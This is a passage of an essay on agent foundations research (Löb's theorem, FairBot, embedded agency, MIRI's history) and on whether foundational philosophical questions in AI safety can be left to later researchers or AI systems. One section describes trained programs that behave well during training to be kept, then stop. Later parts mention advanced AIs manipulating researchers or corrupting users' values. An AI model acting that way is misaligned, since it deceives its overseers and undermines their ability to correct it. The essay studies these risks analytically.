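In this prisoner's dilemma, you get one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 2. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought that truly rational players would cooperate, which he called superrationality. He argued that if both reason equally well about the same situation, they will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each and 1 each, so they should cooperate. Most decision theorists were unconvinced, because being similar to the other player doesn't obviously give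 you a reason to act as if you could choose for both.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied computer programs that play the game and can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant comment in one program's code would make the two defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither will finish.

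The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

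Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb showed that if one can prove "□P → P" (if there is a proof of P, then P is true), one can already prove P. The argument is short:

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "□L → P".
2. If there is a proof of L, then there is a proof of "□L → P". There is also a proof of □L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of P. So □L → □P, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this.
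3. By assumption, one can prove □P → P. It follows that □L → P.
4. But that is L itself. So there is now a proof of L, which makes □L provable, and P follows.

Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first":

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
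4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so it cooperates.

The two programs need not be copies. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different axioms. FairBot misses an opportunity, because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. To defend this, they compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, which few people would feel obliged to repay by infecting their friends.

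This work leaves out much of Hofstadter's question, although Muehlhauser thought it had mostly turned superrationality into mathematics. Hofstadter's players know only that they are equally rational, whereas these programs have a perfect copy of each other's code and as much time as they need. The 2016 paper proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, so the programs no longer need unlimited time, but they still need to read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

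The result also depends on what each program tries to prove. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, they will defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same five steps as above, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Somebody still has to explain why a rational agent should look for a proof of one thing and not the other.

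There is also no best program, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some weaker but still interesting sense of "best" exists. They also leave open what happens when there are several ways to cooperate and the players prefer different ones, or when three players have to divide a prize. Those are questions about bargaining, which people who want to cooperate often find difficult.

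### Agents inside the world they reason about

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had come to see many of their problems as parts of one problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. The usual theories of rational action suit Alexei quite well. A standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. No clear boundary separates her from it, she is much smaller than it, she can alter herself, and she is made of parts that might start working against each other.

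Even a trivial choice becomes puzzling for Emmy. Suppose that a program can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what it will get from each action. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0":

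1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. In that case the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic "if I take the $10, I get $0" counts as true whenever I don't take the $10.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

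The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate makes this program choose the smaller sum, and more computation won't fix the problem. The program has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it provably won't take, and the usual theories of probability and logic give no sensible answer. The question is easy for Alexei because the theory treats his choice as an input from outside the game.

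Demski and Garrabrant study these problems because they think people are using "the wrong basic concepts" of agency, and that it would be bad if AI developers were still using them when they built very powerful systems. They aren't trying to draw direct lines from each problem to a particular failure, and nobody at MIRI expected a real AI to lose $5 in this way. Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) calls the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 got into trouble when they subtracted infinity from both sides of "8 + infinity = infinity". An ordinary student today can avoid this because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts.

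This is a more modest aim than solving the original problem, and it suits the results above. FairBot, for example, corrects the belief that rational programs cannot cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But it is much harder to tell when people have become less confused than when they have proved a theorem. Soares concedes that outsiders would have to judge the progress mainly by abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations.

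### Whether the theories apply to trained networks

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of the field, explained why he doubted that this research would help. He agreed that Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfactory. His main doubt was whether better theories of the same kind would describe the AI systems people actually build. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and nobody writes down axioms for how it should reason. One might describe such a network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, but Dewey expected this to help little in predicting how the network would fail. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic theory of this sort to find or fix a problem in a real system.

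Dewey also noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he thought training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20% if hardly anyone did other safety research, and at about 10% given the other research that people were likely to do. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

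Soares replied that basic theory helps more generally. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it has caused security flaws ever since. Soares feared that AI developers with poor concepts would make similar early choices without noticing. He also cited Bayesian probability as an idealised theory that helped people design practical methods in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar case for Solomonoff's theory, arguing that its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning.

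These replies show that idealised theories can be useful, which Dewey hadn't denied, but not that these particular theories will be. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety, and note that people have made various arguments about whether and how it would help. The theory has to be complete and efficient enough if researchers hope to build an AI from it, but a partial theory may be enough if they only want to help other people notice mistakes.

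Since 2017, the most capable AI systems have continued to be trained neural networks, which is the situation Dewey worried about. It is hard to name one that anyone has made safer with a logical inductor or a proof about FairBot.

But some of the ideas in *Embedded Agency* apply directly to trained networks. Training searches a huge range of possible programs, and it may find one that pursues a different goal from the one it was selected for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they invented birth control. A program with a different goal might behave well during training so that its developers keep it, then stop behaving well afterward.

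Demski and Garrabrant show mathematically why testing can't rule this out in general. Some programs print 1 for a while and then print 0, where a 0 represents a catastrophe. As the length of such programs increases, the longest possible wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function. So testers have no computable rule for how long they must watch a program of a given length before they can trust it completely. This is a worst case, and real networks may behave much better. Still, it is a formal result about testing, which developers do every day, and it doesn't require the program to reason by proving theorems.

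### What became of the programme

MIRI made agent foundations its main activity in about 2013 and published a research agenda the following year. From 2017 it put more effort into a new line of work in which engineers built software to test ideas about safer kinds of optimisation, and it kept most of the details private. That work lasted until about 2020, and MIRI then spent several years looking for a better approach.

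Early in 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The newsletter mentioned continued support for technical research, but by August Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes it as "very unlikely" that the whole alignment field would progress fast enough, so the stated reason was the field's speed rather than any flaw found in the questions.

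*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the old complaint that AIXI stands outside its world. It studies the simplest repair, in which the agent uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this agent can fail in a world that just repeats each action back to it. A person would notice the pattern almost at once, but for some sequences of actions the agent never properly learns it. After a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one, the agent does learn this pattern and any other deterministic one. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure. Their results show that the suspected problem is real, but narrower than people had assumed.

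They think more highly of reflective oracles, an earlier solution from MIRI. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and gives a random answer where any definite one would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to the oracle can learn about each other the same way they learn about everything else. But they need unlimited computing power, so the theory still doesn't cover a reasoner as limited as Emmy.

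*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares agents that keep their beliefs about the world separate from their beliefs about themselves with agents that don't. Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely. In one, it takes the left door 90% of the time, and there is a prize behind both doors. In the other, it takes the right door 90% of the time, and there is no prize. An agent that keeps the two kinds of belief separate puts the probability of a prize at 50%, whichever door it takes. An agent that treats its own action as one more fact about the world takes going left as evidence that it is in the first world, so it raises the probability to 90%, even though its choice of door has no effect on whether there is a prize. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether a rational agent should treat its own choices as evidence in this way. The mathematics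 defines both options exactly, but we still have to choose between them.

Researchers also still study FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which is about artificial agents that can take each other's programs into account, includes a new derivation of FairBot's cooperation. Like the original derivation, it assumes that everything provable from the axioms is true.

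### Which questions became technical

In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI rated its progress in each area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The ratings give some idea of which questions mathematics helped to answer.

| Area | A central question | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and induction | What should a limited reasoner believe about mathematics, and about a world that contains it? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
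| Decision theory | What would happen if an agent did something else? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in successors | When can an agent rely on a successor cleverer than itself? | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | How can a system be made to let people correct it? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | How can a system learn what people value? | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The pattern fits Chalmers's finding that, in philosophy generally, formal results bring more agreement about logic and mathematics than about ethics. But these are a research group's marks for its own work, and the group didn't put equal effort into every area. In its technical agenda, MIRI noted that the design of reliable agents offered more tractable questions than its other two challenges, tolerating human error and learning good values. The low marks may partly reflect where its mathematicians chose to spend their time.

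On the evidence above, four questions became technical in the sense that researchers stated them exactly and proved an answer:

- How can a predictor outside the world do nearly as well as every computable rival?
- Can a computable reasoner have beliefs about mathematics that no efficient trader can exploit?
- Can programs that read each other's code cooperate without the risk of being exploited?
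- Can agents with unlimited computing power learn about each other without going round in circles?

Each of these is a narrower version of an older question that is still open. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because it doesn't specify which language to describe emeralds in, and FairBot doesn't establish whether two strangers should trust each other. Researchers have made less progress on the question of what would happen if an agent acted differently. They have good examples of wrong answers, such as the program that takes the $5, but no agreed test for a right one.

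Questions about values have moved least toward mathematics, and Soares illustrates why. Suppose that we care only about diamonds, and that an AI's model of the world is a computer program. To pursue our goal, the AI must find the diamonds in that program, and nobody knows a general way to do that. We might teach it to look for carbon atoms joined in the right pattern. But if it later adopts a better theory in which the basic objects are protons and neutrons, it may conclude that the world contains no carbon and start searching for some. The company that wants its AI adviser never to manipulate anyone would have to solve the same problem for manipulation, which, unlike carbon, has no agreed definition.

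## The argument that foundational work can wait

Since researchers in agent foundations have made least progress on questions about values, one might conclude that they started too early. Stated in full, the case for waiting runs as follows:

1. Foundational questions, such as what an agent is or what manipulation is, will become technical questions.
2. Later researchers or AI systems will be better than we are at answering technical questions.
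3. Nobody needs the answers before then.
4. People will be able to trust the answers that those researchers or AI systems give.
5. Therefore people should spend their effort on something else for now.

If (2) is false, we gain nothing by waiting. If (3) is false, the answers will come too late. If (4) is false, they may come in time, but we may not be able to tell whether to rely on them. The conclusion also requires that we have something better to do in the meantime.

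### What Russell's claim can support

Russell's claim is relevant only to (1), and the history of philosophy is only weak evidence for that premise. Even if that evidence were stronger, it would not show when people will need to know what manipulation is, or whether the machines they ask will be honest.

The words "will become" are also misleading, because they suggest a change that happens by itself. Questions about calculation became technical because Turing analysed what a human clerk does when calculating. In all the examples, questions became technical because somebody worked on them, so the examples can't show that the work is unnecessary, and at most suggest that somebody else will do it.

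Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, makes a similar point about alignment as a whole. He adds in his essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he cautions, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

A defender of waiting can reply that later researchers or AI systems will do the formalising too. In that case (2) is too weak, because it concerns only technical questions and we would be handing over questions that nobody has yet put into technical form. Whoever takes them on will have to choose the right formal problem and notice what it leaves out. An AI that could prove any theorem would be little use to the company with the AI adviser until somebody had defined manipulation. So the argument requires successors who are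 better at philosophy as well as mathematics, and Russell's claim is no evidence that we will have them.

Another argument for waiting is that the necessary mathematics may not exist yet. In *2014 Fields Medals and Nevanlinna Prize anounced*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines a theory for determining how much any physical system is suffering. The commenter expects it to require mathematics that nobody has invented, and thinks it counterproductive to look for the theory before that mathematics exists. This may well be true of suffering, but people often invent the mathematics they need while working on a question, as Turing did with his machine.

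### Bostrom's deferred gratification

The best arguments for waiting don't depend on (1). Bostrom opens the last chapter of *Superintelligence* with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes the passage at length and largely defends it, though he expects it to anger colleagues.

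Bostrom sees some truth in the joke because a discovery mostly makes information available sooner. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem that others would have proved ten years later. The mathematician's contribution is whatever good the theorem does during those ten years. That contribution could be large if engineers use the theorem immediately, or if it makes other important and urgent work possible. Otherwise it could be close to nothing, however hard the proof was.

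Bostrom then applies this to philosophy. A superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would be better than today's thinkers at answering fundamental questions. So we could leave some of the "eternal questions" to "our hopefully more competent successors" and concentrate on making sure we have such successors. Bostrom calls this a strategy of "deferred gratification". It would make sense even if the fundamental nature of reality never became a technical question, because the successors would be better at philosophy too.

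Bostrom moderates the proposal in a footnote. He suggests only that "at the margin" some of the best minds might move from pure mathematics and philosophy to problems where getting the solution a little sooner matters.

An example from Häggström shows why this qualification matters. Two teams of mathematicians, working almost independently, announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without them a proof would have taken another ten years. By Bostrom's measure, neither team achieved anything, because the other would have supplied the proof anyway. But together they brought it forward by ten years, and that gain would have been lost if both had reasoned this way in advance and stopped work. The measure can help one researcher decide what to do, given what others are doing, but it can't show that everyone could safely stop. In a field as small as agent foundations,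 a researcher who leaves a question alone can rarely count on another team to work on it.

It is also hard to know when people will need a result. A commenter on Häggström's post points out that Google's original search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, proved early in the twentieth century. If the proof had come fifty years later, Google would still have had it in time, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Nobody could have known this when the theorem was new. Häggström answers that we have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. That is fair, but the uncertainty is also a reason not to be very confident of (3).

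Another objection, from the LessWrong discussion, is that Bostrom treats different kinds of intellectual work as interchangeable. A logician who stops working on the theory of agents won't necessarily be good at testing neural networks or persuading governments, so moving people to other work may achieve less than the argument implies.

Bostrom would defer only the philosophical questions we don't need to answer to get competent successors. He never proposed deferring the problems that bear on humanity's survival, which have a deadline. We can leave the nature of reality to our successors, but leaving them the question of how to make them trustworthy would mean trusting them before we know the answer.

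Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that even safety could wait. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with trying to stop overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he didn't see how to work on them productively yet. Progress since then has made that timescale look much too long.

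One reader replied that people would easily see overpopulation on Mars coming, whereas the point at which safety work becomes productive might not be obvious and might come too late. The reader wondered whether sceptics could name in advance a sign that they should start, such as an AI passing some test of human-like performance. This would be useful for anyone who defers a question, because without such a sign, waiting can seem just as reasonable each year until the answer is overdue.

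### How many problems need solving first

In December 2022 Leike published *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, which defends the company's plan to have AI systems do a growing share of alignment research. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai asked whether the plan would also require automating philosophy. Otherwise, Dai thought, alignment research might have to wait for human philosophers "while the world passes them by".

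Leike was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate. One can easily imagine an AI writing a very persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute. But Leike doubted that preventing the most serious misalignment required solving many new philosophical problems.

This reply supports (3) and makes (4) less important. If we don't need the answer to a question yet, it doesn't matter whether we could trust an AI's answer to it. The reply doesn't depend on Russell's view, since solving a problem can be unnecessary for preventing disaster whether or not anyone ever finds a method for solving it.

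Leike gave two examples of problems to leave off the list. Many problems about rationality, decision theory and game theory would count as "model capabilities". The question of which beings matter morally could wait a while, at least for longtermists, who think our effects on the long-run future matter most.

Dai disagreed, arguing that if AIs get decision theory wrong, they could lose much of the future's potential value, however the mistake is classified. Dai seems right that the way we classify a problem doesn't determine when we need an answer. Perhaps Leike meant that developers will improve their models' decisions anyway by making the models more capable. That would be a reason to leave the problem alone, but it needs its own evidence. On moral status, Dai objected that longtermism might be false, in which case a delay could allow a moral atrocity. Dai also pointed out that even a short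 list of unsolved problems can be serious, since one of them may be enough to hold up the plan.

When a reader asked which problems were on the list, Dai named seven areas, including ethics, the philosophy of mind and bargaining, and said that they mattered even for an AI that only assists people. Much of the difference between Dai and Leike comes from what they want the answers for. Leike is counting problems we must solve to avoid the worst kind of misalignment. Dai also counts problems that could make a surviving civilisation waste its future. We may need few philosophical answers to avoid disaster but many for things to go really well, so anyone who asserts (3) should specify the purpose for which the answers aren't needed.

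In 2023 OpenAI announced a deferral plan with a mid-2027 deadline. A new team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, as Leike explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in 2024. Under such a plan, people hand over much of the technical problem along with any philosophy it contains. If the short list has anything on it, either people must solve those problems before the automated researcher starts, or it must be able to solve them.

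Dai proposed that developers find out early which of these is the case by training AI in all the kinds of reasoning alignment research requires at once, instead of starting with the easy ones and leaving philosophy until last. If philosophy turned out to be much harder for the AI to learn, they would have some warning before the whole plan depended on it.

### Carlsmith's next few steps

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires right answers to questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory. But he thinks we don't need to answer these questions now, or even to "meta-solve" them, which means being confident about what procedure would lead to the answers. "We need to take the next few steps well", he writes, but we don't have to know the whole path or where it goes. People have always been in this position, and he doesn't think advanced AI changes that. In his view,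 some writers on alignment have set themselves the much larger task of guaranteeing a good future in advance.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why the next steps may not take much philosophy:

- The worst behaviour is easy to recognise. We don't need a subtle theory to know that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.
- Borderline cases often matter less. If we value life, we may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive. But whatever makes the case doubtful also makes the pattern less like the living things we care about.
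- A concept has to withstand only the pressure that an actual AI puts on it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might fill the world with odd objects that barely count as paperclips. An AI that merely tries to keep its statements honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, has less reason to seek out odd cases.
- People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and life goes on. A mistake is an existential catastrophe only if it sends us down the wrong path more or less permanently.

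He suggests an order of work:

1. Build AIs that don't go rogue, and have them help with tasks for which their concepts and ways of reasoning needn't match ours closely. Carlsmith includes experimental work on alignment and, more controversially, a lot of conceptual research, meaning research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily check. One example is constructing the argument that a new kind of AI is safe to release.
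2. Use these AIs to work out how to handle questions that do require a close match. People might train AIs that think more as humans do, emulate human brains on computers, or find ways to leave these decisions to ordinary human judgement.

This is a much better plan than just waiting, because it includes a reason to expect better tools and a use for them. It also makes clear that the questions people need answered during the first stage can't wait. Carlsmith's example is manipulation. Most of the advanced AIs helping with the research would be able to manipulate the researchers. If preventing that takes a very human-like concept of manipulation, the researchers need that concept before they can safely use the AIs that were going to help them find it.

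In a comment on the essay, Dai adds that if AIs turn out to lag in philosophy, it would probably be too late by then to pause. Carlsmith's plan works best if people can stop between the two stages, examine what they have built and change course. If competition pushes them straight from the first stage to the second, they may hand over the difficult questions without deciding to.

The advice to take only the next few steps has a related difficulty. Carlsmith accepts that a wrong answer can be catastrophic if it gets locked in and becomes hard to reverse. To take the next step well, we therefore need to know whether we can reverse it. That is much less than knowing the full path, but for some steps it may already involve hard questions about agency and values.

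### When early work pays

In a 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when a given amount of work does most to reduce existential risk. He found one main reason to do it later, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less clearly we can see it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that policy work mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

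Several considerations favour working early:

- Course setting. If people are heading in the wrong direction, they waste less effort the sooner someone notices.
- Self-improvement. Skills and good organisation last, so it makes sense to acquire them first, as students do when they take a degree at the start of a career.
- Growth. Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
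- Serial depth. Some work has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least certain how much this mattered.

He judged it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work that set a better direction or led to growth might be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended more work on direction and growth for the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after.

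Foundational research is hard to place in this scheme. It is specific enough to miss its target easily, as MIRI's work on theorem-proving agents may have done in a field dominated by trained neural networks. But if it shows other people that they have been using the wrong concepts, it changes their course, and Ord's reasoning favours doing that early. It can also have serial depth, as when Hutter needed Solomonoff's formula to define AIXI.

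Ord allows that some specific research is useful early because of its side effects, which can include showing whether a risk is credible or making a subject respectable enough to attract academics. A commenter adds that people learn things by doing research that they would not learn by planning it. Experience with trained networks partly supports this, since the worry about programs that behave well only during training is more useful to developers than most of the theorems from the same line of research.

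Ord's advice also depended on how much time was left. In the surveys he cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. OpenAI's 2023 plan allowed four years. With so little time, there is less to gain by waiting for a clearer view, but growth and investment also have less time to produce returns. Ord gave the example of money in the stock market, which might buy twice as much work after two or three decades.

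A short deadline favours starting on the foundational questions that people could make useful progress on before it arrives, rather than on all of them. A theory that needs five discoveries in sequence, each taking several years, won't be ready in four years even if work starts today. For the other questions, people would have to rely on AI, get more time, or manage without the answer.

### An illustrative calculation

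A simple model can show how the choice between doing foundational work now and preparing AI to do it depends on when people need the answer. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an organisation can fund either early work on a foundational question or work on making AI systems trustworthy researchers. Let p be the chance that people need the answer before AI can supply it.

- If people do need the answer that early, the early work adds 0.10 to the chance of success, and the work on AI researchers adds nothing.
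- If they don't, the work on AI researchers adds 0.05, and the early work adds nothing.

On average, early work then adds 0.10 × p, and work on AI researchers adds 0.05 × (1 − p).

| p | Gain from early work | Gain from work on AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 33.3% | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.025 |

The two options are equally good when 0.10 × p = 0.05 × (1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. If p is higher, the organisation does better to fund the early work. Early work can therefore be the better choice even if AI will probably be able to supply the answer in time. This assumes that early work, when it helps at all, helps twice as much as the alternative. If nearsightedness reduced the benefit of early work from 0.10 to 0.01, p would have to exceed 5/6, or about 83%, for early work to be the better choice.

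The model assumes, probably wrongly, that each kind of work is useless in the other case. People who have studied a question for years may be better at judging an AI's answer to it. If early work also added 0.02 when the answer could wait, the two options would be equally good at a p of about 23%. But trustworthy AI researchers might supply answers sooner, so funding work on them could reduce p. The model also leaves out attempts to gain time, such as the halt to advanced AI development that MIRI's leaders came to favour.

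In the model, the gains are fixed, so the best choice is to spend everything on whichever option is ahead. Real organisations have more reason to divide their money, because each of the first few people working on a neglected question usually adds more than the hundredth person working on a popular one. Their staff also can't all switch between proving theorems and training AI systems.

The term "success" also leaves out how much failures differ in severity. A company that uses a poor definition of manipulation for a month and then corrects it has failed much less badly than one whose customers can no longer tell that anything is wrong. A chance of preventing the second kind of failure should count for more than an equal chance of preventing the first.

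Finally, p varies from one foundational question to another. The company with the AI adviser needs a usable answer about manipulation before it releases the adviser, so p may be high for that question. It may be close to zero for Russell's question of whether good and evil matter to the universe.

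## Philosophical questions that may need answers early

The case for waiting holds only if nobody needs answers to foundational questions before later researchers or machines can supply them. This may be true of some questions and false of others, so we have to check each one. The deadline for a question is the point at which a person or machine has to act on some answer to it, even if nobody has found the right one.

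### Five ways for AI to go well

Wei Dai thinks a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai lists the ways in which AI could still go well, supposing that everything else about the AI goes well. Dai thought of three and later added two that other people had suggested. Each has a weakness, some of which came up only in the discussion below the essay:

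1. People answer all the important questions first and program the answers into the AI. They would have to finish in time, and these are questions that people find very hard.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which here means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program that into the AI, and it answers the questions. But what makes philosophical reasoning good is another hard philosophical question.
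3. The AI learns philosophy from people, or consults simulations of them. Experiments can show that an AI has learned science badly, but philosophy has no equivalent check.
4. People stop technological progress after AI arrives and before anyone settles space, then spend thousands or millions of years on the questions. Everyone who could break the agreement has to keep it.
5. AIs accept correction from their users, some of whom care about philosophy. The AIs keep these users safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. This fails if something corrupts the users' values first, or if ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

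Dai claims that competition, poor coordination and human weakness make it hard to get through any of these without something going wrong, but not that any of them is impossible.

One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list was never meant to be complete, and that if people look for a solution for some time and every plausible approach seems difficult, that is evidence the problem is hard. This is reasonable, though the evidence is fairly weak if few people have looked. The same reader gave the example of Soviet physicists who rejected one approach for years because of a mathematical problem at its foundations. That approach led to quantum electrodynamics, the most precise theory in physics, even though the problem remains unsolved.

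Another reader asked whether people need right answers for a pretty good future or only for the best possible one. Dai thought there was a significant chance that a pretty good future would not need much philosophy, but didn't want to rely on that. The reader accepted this as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, though not as proof that we are doomed without it.

### Whether an AI that accepts correction could help

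In a draft newsletter comment on Dai's essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about AIs that accept correction. He thought people would eventually answer these questions if they solved alignment and enough of those overseeing the AIs cared about philosophy. He was very uncertain, and noted that almost nobody was working on the problem.

Dai answered that AI might corrupt people's values before they got that far, either by accident or because somebody used it for that purpose.

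Shah considered deliberate corruption an incentive problem, which policy work might solve. To prevent accidental corruption, people who worry about their values drifting could tell the AI, and an AI that accepts correction would then take care.

Dai saw several difficulties. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs will probably do what ordinary users want, and those users would have to be careful too. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, the companies gain tremendous power, which also corrupts people. A cautious AI in a fast-changing world would also need to ask its users many questions, which might change what the users value.

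Shah replied that AI could help with this as well. People could work with it on a theory of how values become corrupted, and it could hold back any risky questions until the theory was ready. He thought Dai's points might show there was no hope, but he didn't think they showed that people should put extra effort into these problems now.

Dai had meant them as reasons to put more effort into the other approaches. An AI that understood philosophical reasoning could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and might later undo any corruption. Shah asked why people couldn't develop that understanding with an AI, which should be easier. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much.

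Shah pointed out that this could mean two things. Metaphilosophy may be too hard for AI whatever people do today, which gives them no reason to start now. Or AI may be unable to help because people didn't start earlier, but he saw no argument for that.

Dai and Shah traced much of their disagreement to whether such an AI could help with hard philosophy at all. Dai expected developers to spend more on technical skills, because customers want them more. Shah expected AIs to have roughly the human mix of abilities, since he thought they would develop in a similar way. Dai conceded this might happen, since nobody understands why humans acquired their philosophical ability, but he thought it was risky to rely on. Shah called that a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic, but cut the optimism from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

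Shah is right that the difficulty of a question is no reason to start on it early. But early work can be useful even if AI later does most of the philosophy, because people who have studied a question are better able to judge an AI's answer. Shah's reply also doesn't answer Dai's point that if people's values become corrupted before they adopt a safer kind of AI, probably nobody will reverse the damage. Both reasons for starting early apply most to the philosophical questions people must get roughly right to remain good judges of everything else.

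A later commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* draws on Russell's history to propose listing the questions that matter for alignment and have only philosophical hypotheses so far, then finding scientific answers to them. AI could speed this up, but the commenter admits that relying on AI before solving alignment is a chicken-and-egg problem.

### What later AI can and cannot take over

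In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. They also consider the argument that people should prepare only for alignment and leave everything else until later. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems.

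MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the conclusion in some cases. For example, if AI will soon be much faster at discovering drugs, there is less to gain from searching for them by hand today. But they think it fails in several others:

- The problem may come before the help. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.
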